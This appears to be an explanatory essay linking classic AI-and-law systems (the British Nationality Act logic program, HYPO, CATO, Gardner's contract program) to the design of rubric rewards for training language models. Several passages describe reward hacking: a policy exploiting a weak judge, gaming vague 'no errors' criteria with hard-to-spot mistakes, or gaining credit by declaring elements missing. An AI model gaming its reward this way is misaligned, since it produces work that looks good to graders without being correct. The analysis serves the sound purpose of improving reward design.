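# Computational models of legal reasoning and the design of rubric rewards for AI training

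## Rubric rewards and the structure of a legal claim

Computational models of legal reasoning are formal descriptions of how lawyers and courts get from the facts of a dispute to a legal conclusion, precise enough for a computer to run. AI and law researchers have built them since the 1970s. A rubric reward is a newer device used to train language models. It consists of a list of criteria for a good answer and a rule that combines an answer's results on those criteria into a single number, which training then increases. To reproduce expert judgement with either method, designers must specify the parts of that judgement and how they depend on one another. Builders of legal models put much of their effort into these dependencies, while designers of rubric rewards have mostly just added up the results for each part.

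### How a list of criteria becomes a reward

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of evaluation criteria covering several dimensions of performance. Most criteria carry a weight. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), qualified lawyers wrote rubrics for 500 legal questions, each with 10 to 30 criteria and whole-number weights between -10 and 10. A weight of 8 or more marks a point the answer must include to address the question. A negative weight marks a fault, such as discussing a section of the tax code that is irrelevant to the problem.

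A model learns from a rubric through reinforcement learning: it tries out answers, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that received higher numbers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the procedure in a plain form. The model in training, called the policy, writes 16 answers to the same prompt. A second language model, the judge, checks each answer against each criterion separately and returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A formula then combines the scores:

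$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, s_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *s<sub>j</sub>* the judge's score on criterion *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* its weight. With positive weights, dividing by their total keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. Gunjal's team fixed the weights by category, from 1.0 for an essential criterion down to 0.3 for an optional one. The training algorithm compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the policy to make the better-scoring answers more probable.

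Aggregation combines the scores on individual criteria into one reward. In flat aggregation, the reward is a weighted sum in which each criterion's weight stays the same regardless of the scores on the others. Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating, and this variant did best in their tests. An overall rating may well account for dependence between criteria, but it doesn't show how, whereas a reader can trace every point in a weighted sum to a criterion.

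What the policy learns follows from the quantity that training maximises, which Shan and Shao write as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy π<sub>θ</sub>. The second penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The purpose of the rubric enters only through *r*. If some behaviour raises *r* without improving the work, training still favours it, which results in reward hacking.

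Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with a weak judge, and had a panel of three stronger models rescore the answers on the same rubrics. The weak judge's reward rose steeply while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, among the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. That gap came from the judge's mistakes. Even when the judge makes none, a flat sum of the criterion scores can create a gap between reward and answer quality, as the structure of a legal claim illustrates.

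### Elements, factors, issues and arguments in one claim

In 1980 Tony Mason, who ran a restaurant and lounge in Huntsville, Alabama, created a drink he called Lynchburg Lemonade from Jack Daniel's whiskey, Triple Sec, sweet and sour mix and 7-Up. A sales representative of the distillery learned the recipe there in 1982, and about a year later the company was developing a national promotion of the drink. Mason sued the company for about $13 million, saying it had taken his trade secret, and a jury awarded him one dollar. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals held that there was enough evidence of a trade secret for a jury to consider, and sent the case back because the jury should also have been allowed to consider punitive damages.

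An element is a condition that the law requires for a claim to succeed. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4401. Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), lists five elements: the plaintiff owned or licensed the information; the information was a trade secret at the time of the misappropriation; the defendant improperly acquired, used or disclosed it; the plaintiff suffered harm or the defendant gained unjustly; and the defendant's act was a substantial factor in causing that harm or gain. The plaintiff "must prove all of the following", so the claim fails if any one element is not proved.

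The term "trade secret" has its own conditions. Under the federal definition in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must derive economic value from not being generally known or readily ascertainable. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, an instruction for federal juries, lists actual secrecy as a separate condition, for a total of three. The number of elements in a claim therefore depends partly on drafting, as does the number of criteria in a rubric.

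A factor is a recurring pattern of fact that favours one side without deciding the case. The best-known catalogue comes from CATO, a 1990s tutoring program for law students. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26 of CATO's trade-secret factors. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) formally defines each factor as favouring either the plaintiff or the defendant, and a decided case as a set of factors plus the winner.

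Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, reduces Mason's case to five factors. Three favour Mason. He took security measures (only the bartenders knew the recipe, and they mixed the drink out of customers' sight), his product was unique, and the distillery knew the information was confidential. The other two favour the distillery. Mason disclosed information in negotiations, and an outsider could work out the recipe from the drink.

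Deciding that a factor is present in a set of facts is called ascription, and it takes judgement. CATO has one factor for security measures, which favours the plaintiff, and another for their complete absence, which favours the defendant. Bench-Capon points out that a case may show neither factor, because the plaintiff took some measures but not enough to count in the plaintiff's favour.

An issue is an intermediate legal question that factors help to settle and that bears on the outcome. In CATO, the two main issues are whether the information was a trade secret and whether the defendant misappropriated it. Below them are narrower issues: whether the information was valuable, whether the owner kept it secret, and whether the defendant broke a confidence or used improper means. Issues group the factors by the question they help to settle. For example, the fact that a bartender could copy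 the drink bears on the recipe's value but not on whether the sales representative broke a confidence.

Finally, an argument is a conclusion supported by premises, which the other side can attack. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pattern as a claim, a set of premises and, where needed, a set of exceptions. The distillery argued that Mason had no trade secret because others could easily duplicate the recipe, and it called experienced bartenders to testify to this. The Alabama Court of Civil Appeals called their testimony "a strong factor against" Mason, but held that it could not by itself prevent a finding that he had a trade secret. A jury had to weigh it together with the evidence on his side.

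The same fact can have different legal effects under different laws. The Alabama court used the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Its 1939 text lists the extent of secrecy measures as one of six factors for a court to weigh, so strong evidence on the other five might make up for weak measures. The federal statute requires reasonable measures, and a claim fails without them, however strong the other evidence is. A rubric writer therefore needs to know which law governs the claim.

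### A memo that earns 0.70

Suppose a policy must write a memo on whether a client can win a trade-secret claim under the federal definition, and the client's secrecy measures were reasonable. The memo in the table covers three of the rubric's four criteria well but omits the secrecy measures.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the secret information | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
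| Analyses the secrecy measures correctly | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Analyses the wrongful taking correctly | 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Assesses damages | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **0.70** |

Each of the judge's decisions is right. But without reasonable measures there is no trade secret, and without a trade secret the law gives no damages for the taking, so the damages analysis depends on a point the memo never established. The analysis of the taking has a similar problem, because the statute defines misappropriation as the acquisition, disclosure or use *of a trade secret*. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) coined the term "false credit propagation" for this failure, in which a criterion adds to the reward although the condition that would justify its contribution is missing. In training, if the memos written for the same prompt average 0.55, the memo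 at 0.70 counts as a success, and the update makes its whole pattern more likely, including the gap.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general measure called "failure score retention", the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion and meeting all the others. With positive weights, it equals 1 minus the smallest weight share among the core criteria. If all four of the memo's criteria are core, it is 0.80, the score of a memo that has no damages analysis but meets the other three criteria.

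Raising the weight on secrecy enough to bring the memo down from 0.70 to 0.20 would give too much credit to a memo that analyses only the secrecy measures. The weight would have to go from 3 to 28, because 7/35 is 0.20, and the secrecy-only memo would then earn 28/35, or 0.80. Changing the weights cannot solve the problem because a weighted sum counts each score independently. With the original weights, moving the damages score from 0 to 1 adds 0.20 whatever the other three scores are. Other weights would change that amount, but none would make it depend on secrecy. Experts also do not always choose the right weights. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the less essential criteria, although the panel that judged what was essential consisted of personas played by a language model.

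A rubric's author could write the dependence into the criterion itself, as in "assesses damages after establishing that the information was a trade secret", but the usual drafting rules discourage this. Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to test exactly one thing, and Gunjal and colleagues wanted every item to be checkable in isolation. There is good reason for such rules. When Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the largest group, 32.9%, consisted of criteria that required both A and B but that the judge had credited for only one of them. Splitting criteria up helps the judge, but it also removes the links between them, and adding up the scores does not restore those links. The rubric-writing instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) ask both for criteria that each provide independent information and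 for criteria that test whether intermediate links support the final result.

### Four relations that a sum cannot express

A **prerequisite** is a criterion that must be met for another to earn full credit. The secrecy analysis is a prerequisite of the damages analysis, but not the reverse, since an analysis of secrecy is useful even if the memo never reaches damages. In a 2010 decision that the Judicial Council of California quotes, a California court made a similar point about the first criterion, observing that until the claimed secret is identified, "it will likely be impossible to intelligibly analyze the remaining issues". Withholding credit for one criterion unless another is met is called gating. Hard gating withholds all of the credit, and soft gating withholds part of it. Soft gating may be better here because lawyers often argue on an assumption ("if the measures were reasonable,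 the loss would be..."), and a damages estimate made that way is of some use to a client.

An **activation condition** decides whether a criterion applies at all. In Alabama, punitive damages required at least nominal damages plus malice, wilfulness or reckless disregard of the plaintiff's rights. Under the Judicial Council of California's instruction, *CACI No. 4411. Punitive Damages for Willful and Malicious Misappropriation*, the amount likewise comes up only after a finding of wilful and malicious conduct. If the rubric gains a fifth criterion, "assesses the amount of punitive damages", with weight 2, and the facts show no malice, a flawless memo that rightly leaves the amount alone scores 10/12, or 0.83. Removing the criterion from both the numerator and the denominator restores the score to 1.00. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, takes this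 approach with the 36 of its 129 criteria that apply only to some tasks. When one does not apply, the other criteria in its category absorb its weight.

With an **alternative**, any one of several grounds is enough. A defendant who used the information can have misappropriated it by breaking a confidence or by improper means such as bribery. Bench-Capon reads Mason's case as one of broken confidence. Suppose the rubric splits the wrongful-taking criterion into two, one for each ground, worth 1.5 points each. A memo that fully proves the breach of confidence, and has no reason to mention bribery, can then score at most 0.85. This gives the policy an incentive to argue every theory in every memo, although the Judicial Council tells courts to instruct juries only on the theory that fits the facts. Taking the higher of the two scores, instead of adding them, would treat the grounds as alternatives.

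An **exception** defeats a conclusion that would otherwise hold. The federal statute excludes reverse engineering from improper means. If the distillery had bought the drink and worked out the recipe by tasting it, it would not have used improper means, even if it wanted to copy Mason. A rubric with a negative weight for overlooking the exception subtracts a fixed amount, but the answer keeps its credit for a polished account of a violation that did not occur. Some designers use a veto instead. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models to answer questions about images, cancels the credit for the answer and for the positive criteria when a violation of a "pitfall" criterion is confirmed.

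Legal exceptions are often narrower than a veto over everything, and they can have exceptions of their own. For example, disclosing information to outsiders counts against its secrecy, unless confidentiality terms covered the disclosure. Bench-Capon uses this to explain why Boeing won a 1987 case against a supplier of cockpit windows.

Of these four relations, reward designs treat prerequisites and activation conditions most explicitly. Lv and colleagues offer a formula for both, one of several repairs that appeared in 2026. They state that it does not cover alternatives or relations in which a further fact can reverse a conclusion.

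### The logic of the claim and the logic of the credit

The reward should give the memo full credit for correctly finding that an element of the claim is missing. In NoMeasures, a hypothetical case that Bench-Capon discusses, the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee, which is misappropriation by any standard. But the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders, and it was also available elsewhere, so it was not a trade secret and the defendant wins. A memo for this plaintiff that identifies the missing element, explains why it is missing and advises against suing gives the client what they need. If the reward copied the law's requirement that every element be present, by multiplying the elements together, this memo would get zero.

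Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if element *i* is present on the facts, and *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the memo analyses element *i* correctly. The claim succeeds only if every *e<sub>i</sub>* is 1, but the memo's credit depends on the *s<sub>i</sub>*, and *s<sub>i</sub>* can be 1 when *e<sub>i</sub>* is 0. A gate on the damages criterion should therefore test whether the memo analysed secrecy correctly, not whether the client's secrecy measures were in fact reasonable. The wording of a criterion can easily confuse the two. If the client took no measures, an accurate memo would fail the criterion "establishes that the client took reasonable measures" but could pass "analyses the secrecy measures correctly".

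The "and" joining the elements of the claim still matters to the reward because it helps determine which criteria apply. Once a memo has correctly found that there was no trade secret, there are no damages to assess. If the memo meets the other three criteria but omits damages, flat aggregation gives it 0.80, while treating the damages criterion as inactive gives it 8/8, or 1.00. The points it earns on the criteria that apply depend on whether its analysis is correct.

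Even then, the designer has to choose whether the facts of the case or the memo's own conclusion can deactivate the damages criterion. Suppose the client's measures were reasonable, and a memo identifies the secret and analyses the taking correctly, but wrongly declares the measures inadequate and stops before damages. It scores 5/10, or 0.50, if the damages criterion stays active. If the memo's own conclusion could deactivate the criterion, the score would be 5/8, about 0.63, and the policy would score higher by declaring elements missing. The activation condition therefore has to depend on the facts of the case, so someone must decide before training starts which elements those facts support.

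## Statutes written as logic programs, 1970s and 1980s

The first AI and law programs represented a legal rule as a conclusion with a list of conditions, and checked whether the conclusion followed from the facts. TAXMAN, which L. Thorne McCarty built in the 1970s, applied this method to American corporate tax. *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant* (McCarty, 1980) describes its two layers. The lower layer holds facts about corporations issuing shares, transferring property and distributing dividends. The upper layer holds the statutory rules that classify such transactions as taxable or not. Legal analysis in its simplest form is then a search of the lower layer for patterns defined in the upper one.

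McCarty chose corporate tax because its concepts are artificial and well structured. The law creates shares and dividends, so a programmer can describe them without having to describe ordinary human experience. Lawyers find corporate tax cases more complex than the assault and simple contract cases that law students start with, but the latter are harder for a program because they draw on that experience.

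### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the summer of 1983 a group at Imperial College London applied the method to most of the British Nationality Act 1981, which had come into force that January and had no case law yet to complicate it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The group used Prolog, a programming language in which every rule has the form "A if B and C and ...". *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) explains the result.

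Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act's commencement is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In condensed notation, the program contains these rules:

```
citizen_by_1.1(x, y)     if  born_in_UK(x)
                         and birth_date(x, y)
                         and not_before_commencement(y)
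                         and qualifying_parent(x, y)

qualifying_parent(x, y)  if  parent(z, x) and citizen(z, y)
qualifying_parent(x, y)  if  parent(z, x) and settled(z, y)
```

The letters *x* and *z* stand for people and *y* for a date. Conditions within one rule are joint, so all of them must hold. Two rules with the same conclusion are alternatives, so either is enough. Drawn as a diagram, the rules form an and/or tree. This is the part for citizenship by birth, including section 1(2) on abandoned infants:

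```
British citizen by birth
|
+-- EITHER (section 1(1))
|     born in the UK after commencement
|     AND a parent qualified at the time of birth
|           +-- EITHER a parent was a citizen
|           +-- OR     a parent was settled in the UK
|
+-- OR (section 1(2))
      newborn, found abandoned in the UK after commencement
      AND not known to be born abroad
      AND not known to be born before commencement
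      AND not known that neither parent qualified
```

The six routes in the full tree are birth, adoption, descent, registration, naturalisation and the transfer of existing citizens to the new status at commencement.

To answer a question, Prolog works backwards from the conclusion to its conditions, and from each condition to the rules that define it, until it reaches leaf terms, which no rule defines. For a leaf term, it looks up stored data, calculates (for instance, whether one date precedes another) or asks the user. One chain of definitions runs from "citizen" to "qualifying parent" to "settled", which section 50 defines using the term "ordinarily resident". The chain more or less stops there because, as Kowalski notes in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, the Act only partially defines ordinary residence and provides that time spent in breach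 of the immigration laws does not count.

Sergot and colleagues reproduce a consultation with their program about Peter, who was born on 3 May 1983. When the program prompts for the name of Peter's father, the user can type "why" to see the chain of rules that makes the question relevant. After the program concludes that Peter is a citizen, the user can type "how" to see the rule it applied and the four conditions it established: Peter is alive, acquired citizenship at birth, did so before the date in question and has not lost it since. The user can type "how" again for any of the four.

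The translation took many revisions. Under section 47, a child can become legitimate if the parents later marry, which affects whether the father counts as a parent under the Act. The relation "is a parent of" therefore needed a date, and every rule that used it had to change. By December 1983 a self-contained part of about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer, and Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete Act would take about 500. They tested the program on only a limited number of real and hypothetical people. Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues (2012), in *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers*, call it a feasibility study with ad hoc solutions, although commercial software for government agencies later used the approach.

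### "Unless", and what the program cannot prove

Drafters of legislation often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Section 11(1) turned people who had been citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies, with a right to live in the country, into British citizens at commencement. Section 11(2) excludes some of them unless they meet a further condition. With P for the description of the excluded people and Q for the condition that saves them, the rules are:

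```
citizen_by_11.1(x)  if  UK_and_Colonies_citizen(x)
                    and right_of_abode(x)
                    and not[ barred_by_11.2(x) ]

barred_by_11.2(x)   if  P(x) and not[ Q(x) ]
```

The program interprets "not" as negation as failure. It tries every way of proving the statement in brackets, and if all of them fail, it treats the statement as false. Applicants do not have to disprove the exception, because it has no effect until someone proves P. Sergot and colleagues justify negation as failure with a closed-world assumption, under which anything not known to be true is false.

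That assumption is safe only if the rules are complete. If the programmer overlooks one route to citizenship, the program will wrongly conclude that people who hold citizenship by that route are not citizens. Section 37(4) of the Act expressly rules out any route to the status of Commonwealth citizen other than those in the Act, but most definitions have no such clause. Kowalski proposes allowing negation as failure only for terms whose list of rules someone has declared complete.

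Section 1(2) exposed a worse problem. When a newborn is found abandoned in the United Kingdom, the law presumes, "unless the contrary is shown", that the child was born there to a qualifying parent. The first version of the rule expressed the second half of this presumption as

```
not[ x was not born to a qualifying parent ]
```

Suppose nobody knows who the parents are, and the program interprets both negations as failure to prove. It cannot prove that the child has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the child was not born to one. The statement in brackets then counts as true, the condition fails, and the child does not get citizenship, which is the opposite of the result the Act was meant to produce. The outer "not" may rest on a lack of proof, but the inner one needs positive evidence that neither parent qualified.

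Sergot and colleagues therefore replaced the inner negation with a rule that succeeds only if the program has identified both parents and established that neither qualified. If either parent is unknown, the rule cannot succeed and the child is a citizen. But to prove that a known parent was not a citizen, the program would have to rule out every route to citizenship in the Act. They found this impractical and had the program ask the user instead. If the parents are found later and neither qualified, the program would have to withdraw the child's citizenship, which the Act does not provide for.

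A rubric's judge applies similar defaults. If it notices no errors in a memo, the memo passes the criterion "contains no legal errors", even if the judge missed some. If it misses the memo's discussion of reverse engineering, the memo fails "discusses reverse engineering". The wording of the criterion therefore determines whether the policy gains or loses from what the judge overlooks. A policy under training can exploit the first kind of criterion by making errors that are hard to spot.

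"Unless" can also limit a power. Under section 40, the Secretary of State may deprive certain people of citizenship, but not unless satisfied that their remaining citizens is not conducive to the public good. Let A mean that the minister deprives someone of citizenship, B that the ordinary grounds are met, and C that the minister is satisfied on this point. The correct rule is "A if B and C". Kowalski points out that if the program instead kept "A if B" and added "C if A", it would infer from the fact that the minister had deprived someone of citizenship that the minister must have been satisfied, so the added rule would not constrain the minister. An AI judge makes the same mistake if it reads a confident damages estimate and assumes that the memo must have established a trade secret.

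### What a checklist leaves out

The difference between a tree and a flat sum is easy to calculate. For section 1(1), let *u* be 1 if the person was born in the United Kingdom and 0 otherwise. Let *c* record in the same way whether the birth came after commencement, *p* whether a parent was a citizen and *s* whether a parent was settled. The tree gives

$$\text{citizen}=u\cdot c\cdot\max(p,s)$$

and an exception *e* would add a factor of (1 − *e*). A checklist that gives each of the four conditions a quarter of the credit scores a child with one citizen parent and no settled parent at 0.75, although the child fully qualifies. A child born in the country after commencement with no qualifying parent scores 0.50, although the child has no claim at all under this section.

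Adding a pass mark helps only with simple rules. Weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1 with a pass mark of 5 reproduce section 1(1) exactly. But if a statute grants a status to anyone who meets both A and B, or both C and D, no weighted checklist can reproduce it, although a logic program can express it in just two rules. With weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and a pass mark *t*, the checklist would need *a* + *b* ≥ *t* and *c* + *d* ≥ *t*. It would also have to reject a person who meets only A and C, and another who meets only B and D, so *a* + *c* < *t* and *b* + *d* < *t*. Adding the first two inequalities gives *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 2*t*, but adding the last two gives *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* < 2*t*, so no weights can satisfy all four.

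The "how" command also uses the tree to show the route by which Peter became a citizen, so a user who disagrees can find the exact condition in dispute. Points in a weighted sum can be traced to individual criteria, but the sum doesn't record which criteria depend on others. An and/or tree is therefore a good way for a rubric's author to write down prerequisites, alternatives and exceptions before deciding how much credit to give each.

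### Where the definitions run out

The Act also leaves phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined. Sergot and colleagues observe that such terms occur only at the lowest level of detail, below concrete matters such as dates and places of birth. Their program assumes that the vague condition holds and qualifies its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past cases but left them out because they might not cover every case. Where the Act gives the Secretary of State discretion, the program has an extra condition that the minister has decided to use it.

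Legal philosophers call this property of legal terms open texture. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, illustrates it with a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart says a general word has "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. Bix (1991) traces the idea to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart adds that law can govern large groups only because people share an ability to recognise particular things as instances of general terms. The nationality program lacks this ability and relies on the user to recognise those instances.

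Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, doubted that even the core was secure. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example of a truck in perfect working order, set up in the park as a war memorial. In ordinary speech a truck is a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered this one without asking what the rule was for. Criteria that look plain can raise the same difficulty. A memo may meet the criterion "states the statutory definition of a trade secret" by copying the definition without applying it. Whether it deserves the credit depends on why the lawyer included the criterion, and the judge usually sees only the criterion's wording.

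Breaking a vague term into parts rarely removes the vagueness. In 1987 a larger project translated into a logic program most of the 600 pages of legislation on supplementary benefit, a British welfare payment. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a rule that excuses claimants from being available for work if they are "regularly and substantially engaged" in caring for a severely disabled person. The programmers could separate the caring from the disability, but someone still had to decide how much care is substantial and which disabilities are severe. Their guiding principle was to split terms as little as possible.

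### Gardner's easy and hard questions

Anne Gardner tried to make a program recognise which questions its rules could not settle. According to the abstract of Gardner's dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, a legal program must distinguish the questions it is competent to answer from those that lawyers could seriously argue either way. Gardner worked on offer and acceptance in contract law. Evens's (1989) review of the 1987 book based on the dissertation, *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning*, describes such problems as "rule-guided but not rule-governed", because they depend more on past cases than on statutes.

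Greenspun's *Computer-Aided Law?* follows the program through the book's main example. A buyer telegraphs a seller that he has customers for salt and needs a carload immediately, and asks whether the seller will supply it at $2.40 per hundredweight. The seller wires back, accepting "your offer". The buyer mails a purchase order, then hears of a lower price elsewhere and telegraphs a rejection, which arrives before the order. The program represents the parties' legal position as one of four states, including "no legal relations" and "offer pending", and applies rules to move between them.

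Moving to "offer pending" requires nine conditions to be met. For the first telegram, the program finds eight possible outcomes, only one of which makes the telegram an offer. It sets aside trivial outcomes, such as treating the remark about having customers as the offer itself, and merges those that lead to the same state. Two readings remain: either the telegram was an offer, or it was not, because its terms were too uncertain or the buyer did not seem ready to be bound. By the last message, there are nine possible positions. The program outputs a tree of the hard questions, which Gardner leaves to a judge or jury.

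Greenspun thinks Gardner's main contribution was to separate the steps that need only rules from those that need examples. Nobody disputes that accepting a pending offer makes a contract, so a rule can handle that step. Precedent is a better way to settle whether a telegraphed rejection overrides an acceptance already in the mail. But Gardner had to translate the telegrams into logic by hand, a process Greenspun calls "agonizing", so a person had already done much of the interpreting before the program ran.

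A rubric for the salt problem could use the same distinction. The criterion "identifies whether the first telegram was an offer as an open question, and argues both readings" rewards the skill the problem tests, whereas "concludes that the first telegram was an offer" penalises a competent lawyer who takes the other view. For the effect of accepting a pending offer, the rubric can require the right answer.

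### The layers below the rules

*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) divides the statements in a legal decision into five layers and records which layers various programs cover. The table applies these layers to Mason's claim over the Lynchburg Lemonade recipe. Its last column shows how the paper classifies the nationality program.

| Layer | Example from Mason's case | Covered by the nationality program? |
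|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Testimony about how the bar prepared the drink | No |
| Facts | Only the bartenders knew the recipe | No |
| Factors | Mason took security measures | No |
| Issues | Whether Mason kept the recipe secret | Yes |
| Outcome | Whether Mason wins | Yes |

The missing layers matter little for citizenship by birth, because a birth certificate usually settles where and when a child was born, and a rule can use those facts directly. They matter more for secrecy, because someone has to decide whether Mason's precautions were adequate before a rule about trade secrets can use them. Bench-Capon and Atkinson report that this step, the ascription of factors, has received less attention in AI and law than the others. If a user types "yes" in response to the program's question "Was secrecy maintained?", the user has done the work of the three lower layers, and the program can cite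 only that answer when the user asks "how".

Rubrics leave the same work to the judge, and a strict tree can magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose a memo meets four criteria, and the judge recognises each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A sum with equal weights gives the memo 0.90 on average. If all four criteria are required and the reward is the product of their scores, the memo earns full credit with probability 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.66, and otherwise earns nothing. When either of two grounds is enough, the judge's mistakes can instead inflate the reward. If a memo establishes neither ground and the judge wrongly credits each with probability 0.1, again independently, taking the higher score rewards the memo 19% of the time.

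A designer should therefore check how often the judge agrees with experts on each criterion before making other credit depend on it. If experts disagree about what counts as adequate secrecy, gating the damages credit on "analyses the secrecy measures correctly" makes that credit depend on a disputed judgment too, even if the tree reproduces the statute accurately.

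## Dimensions and factors: reasoning from cases, 1984 to 1997

When a legal term is too vague to settle a dispute, lawyers argue from decided cases. One side cites a case in which a court applied the term to similar facts, and the other side points to the differences. In 1984 Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts began to describe HYPO, a program that constructs such arguments for American trade-secret law. Rissland's student Kevin Ashley wrote his dissertation on it. HYPO compares the facts of a dispute with 33 earlier cases because Ashley (1988), in *Modelling Legal Argument*, found no definition precise enough for a program to deduce from the facts whether a trade-secret claim succeeds. Its main output is a set of arguments for both sides, though it can also report which side has the better precedents.

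### Thirteen dimensions

A dimension is a scale along which facts favour one side more or less strongly. HYPO has thirteen, including these three:

| Dimension | What HYPO compares | What helps the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets disclosed to outsiders | Number of outsiders told | Fewer |
| Security measures | List of precautions taken | More |
| Competitive advantage | Development time and money the defendant saved | Larger savings |

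Each dimension also has prerequisites. The security dimension applies only if the plaintiff is a company with a product, there is development information about that product, the defendant makes a competing product, and something is known about the plaintiff's precautions. If only the last of these is missing, HYPO marks the dimension as a "near miss" that would apply with one more fact. In a rubric, these prerequisites would be activation conditions, so a case with no information about precautions would get no position on the scale rather than the lowest one.

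HYPO compares outsiders by number, but it compares precautions by checking whether one company's include all of the other's. The plaintiff in one case, *Healy*, had taken only minimal measures. USM Corporation had taken those and had also controlled access to its premises, restricted visitors and made employees sign nondisclosure agreements, so USM is stronger on this dimension. If each company had taken precautions that the other lacked, this test would have put neither ahead.

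HYPO ranks whole precedents in the same way. Write *D(x)* for the set of dimensions that apply to case *x*. For a new case *n*, precedent *a* is more on point than precedent *b* if

$$D(b)\cap D(n)\subsetneq D(a)\cap D(n)$$

In words, *a* shares with the new case everything that *b* shares, and something more. Two dimensions, competitive advantage and security measures, apply to USM's dispute. *Space Aero* shares both, and eleven other cases share only one. One of the eleven is *Pressure Science*, which the defendant won even though it gained a head start from the plaintiff's information. USM's opponent can cite *Pressure Science* against an argument that rests on the head start alone, but USM can trump it with *Space Aero*, where the plaintiff had also taken security measures and won.

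HYPO does not rank precedents by the number of shared dimensions alone. In another of Ashley's examples, one precedent shares three dimensions with the new case and another shares two, but neither set contains the other. HYPO ranks them equally, because preferring the one with three would be "comparing apples and oranges".

### Cite, respond, rebut

HYPO's arguments have three steps, which *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) illustrates with a dispute between Crown Industries and Kawneer. Crown made a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors, and Kawneer brought out a competing product. Crown had disclosed its secrets to seven outsiders.

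1. Kawneer cites *Midland-Ross*, in which the plaintiff disclosed its secrets to outsiders and lost.
2. Crown distinguishes that case, because the plaintiff there told 100 outsiders and Crown told only seven. It adds a counterexample, *Data General*, in which the plaintiff told 6,000 and still won.
3. Kawneer distinguishes *Data General*, because the 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's seven had not.

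HYPO then changes a fact to show how the argument would change. If Crown's seven outsiders had also promised confidentiality, *Data General* would share two dimensions with the dispute and *Midland-Ross* only one. Crown could then open its response with a winning precedent more on point than any Kawneer has, so Crown's lawyer knows to look for evidence of such promises.

In the real case, the court also relied on *Midland-Ross* and held that selling the power packs had made the secrets public. Ashley compared HYPO's arguments with the courts' opinions in four cases and concluded that the program compared well with judges and attorneys. The test was small, and all four cases were already in HYPO's database, although the program analysed each afresh.

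### CATO's factors and the hierarchy above them

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989 and developed CATO there with Vincent Aleven, a doctoral student. CATO was meant to teach law students which differences between two cases are worth arguing about. For that purpose, Aleven and Ashley replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, thirteen for each side, each either present or absent. The database grew to 148 cases.

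The factors sit at the bottom of a hierarchy, with issues at the top and "abstract factors", which are intermediate conclusions, in between. An agreement not to disclose (factor F4p, where *p* marks a factor for the plaintiff) supports the abstract factor that the parties had an express confidentiality agreement. A waiver of confidentiality (F23d, for the defendant) cancels that support. Some conflicts have no standard answer. If the defendant deceived the plaintiff (F26p) but also reverse-engineered the product (F25d), the hierarchy links both facts to the question of whether the defendant used questionable means, but someone still has to study the case to decide.

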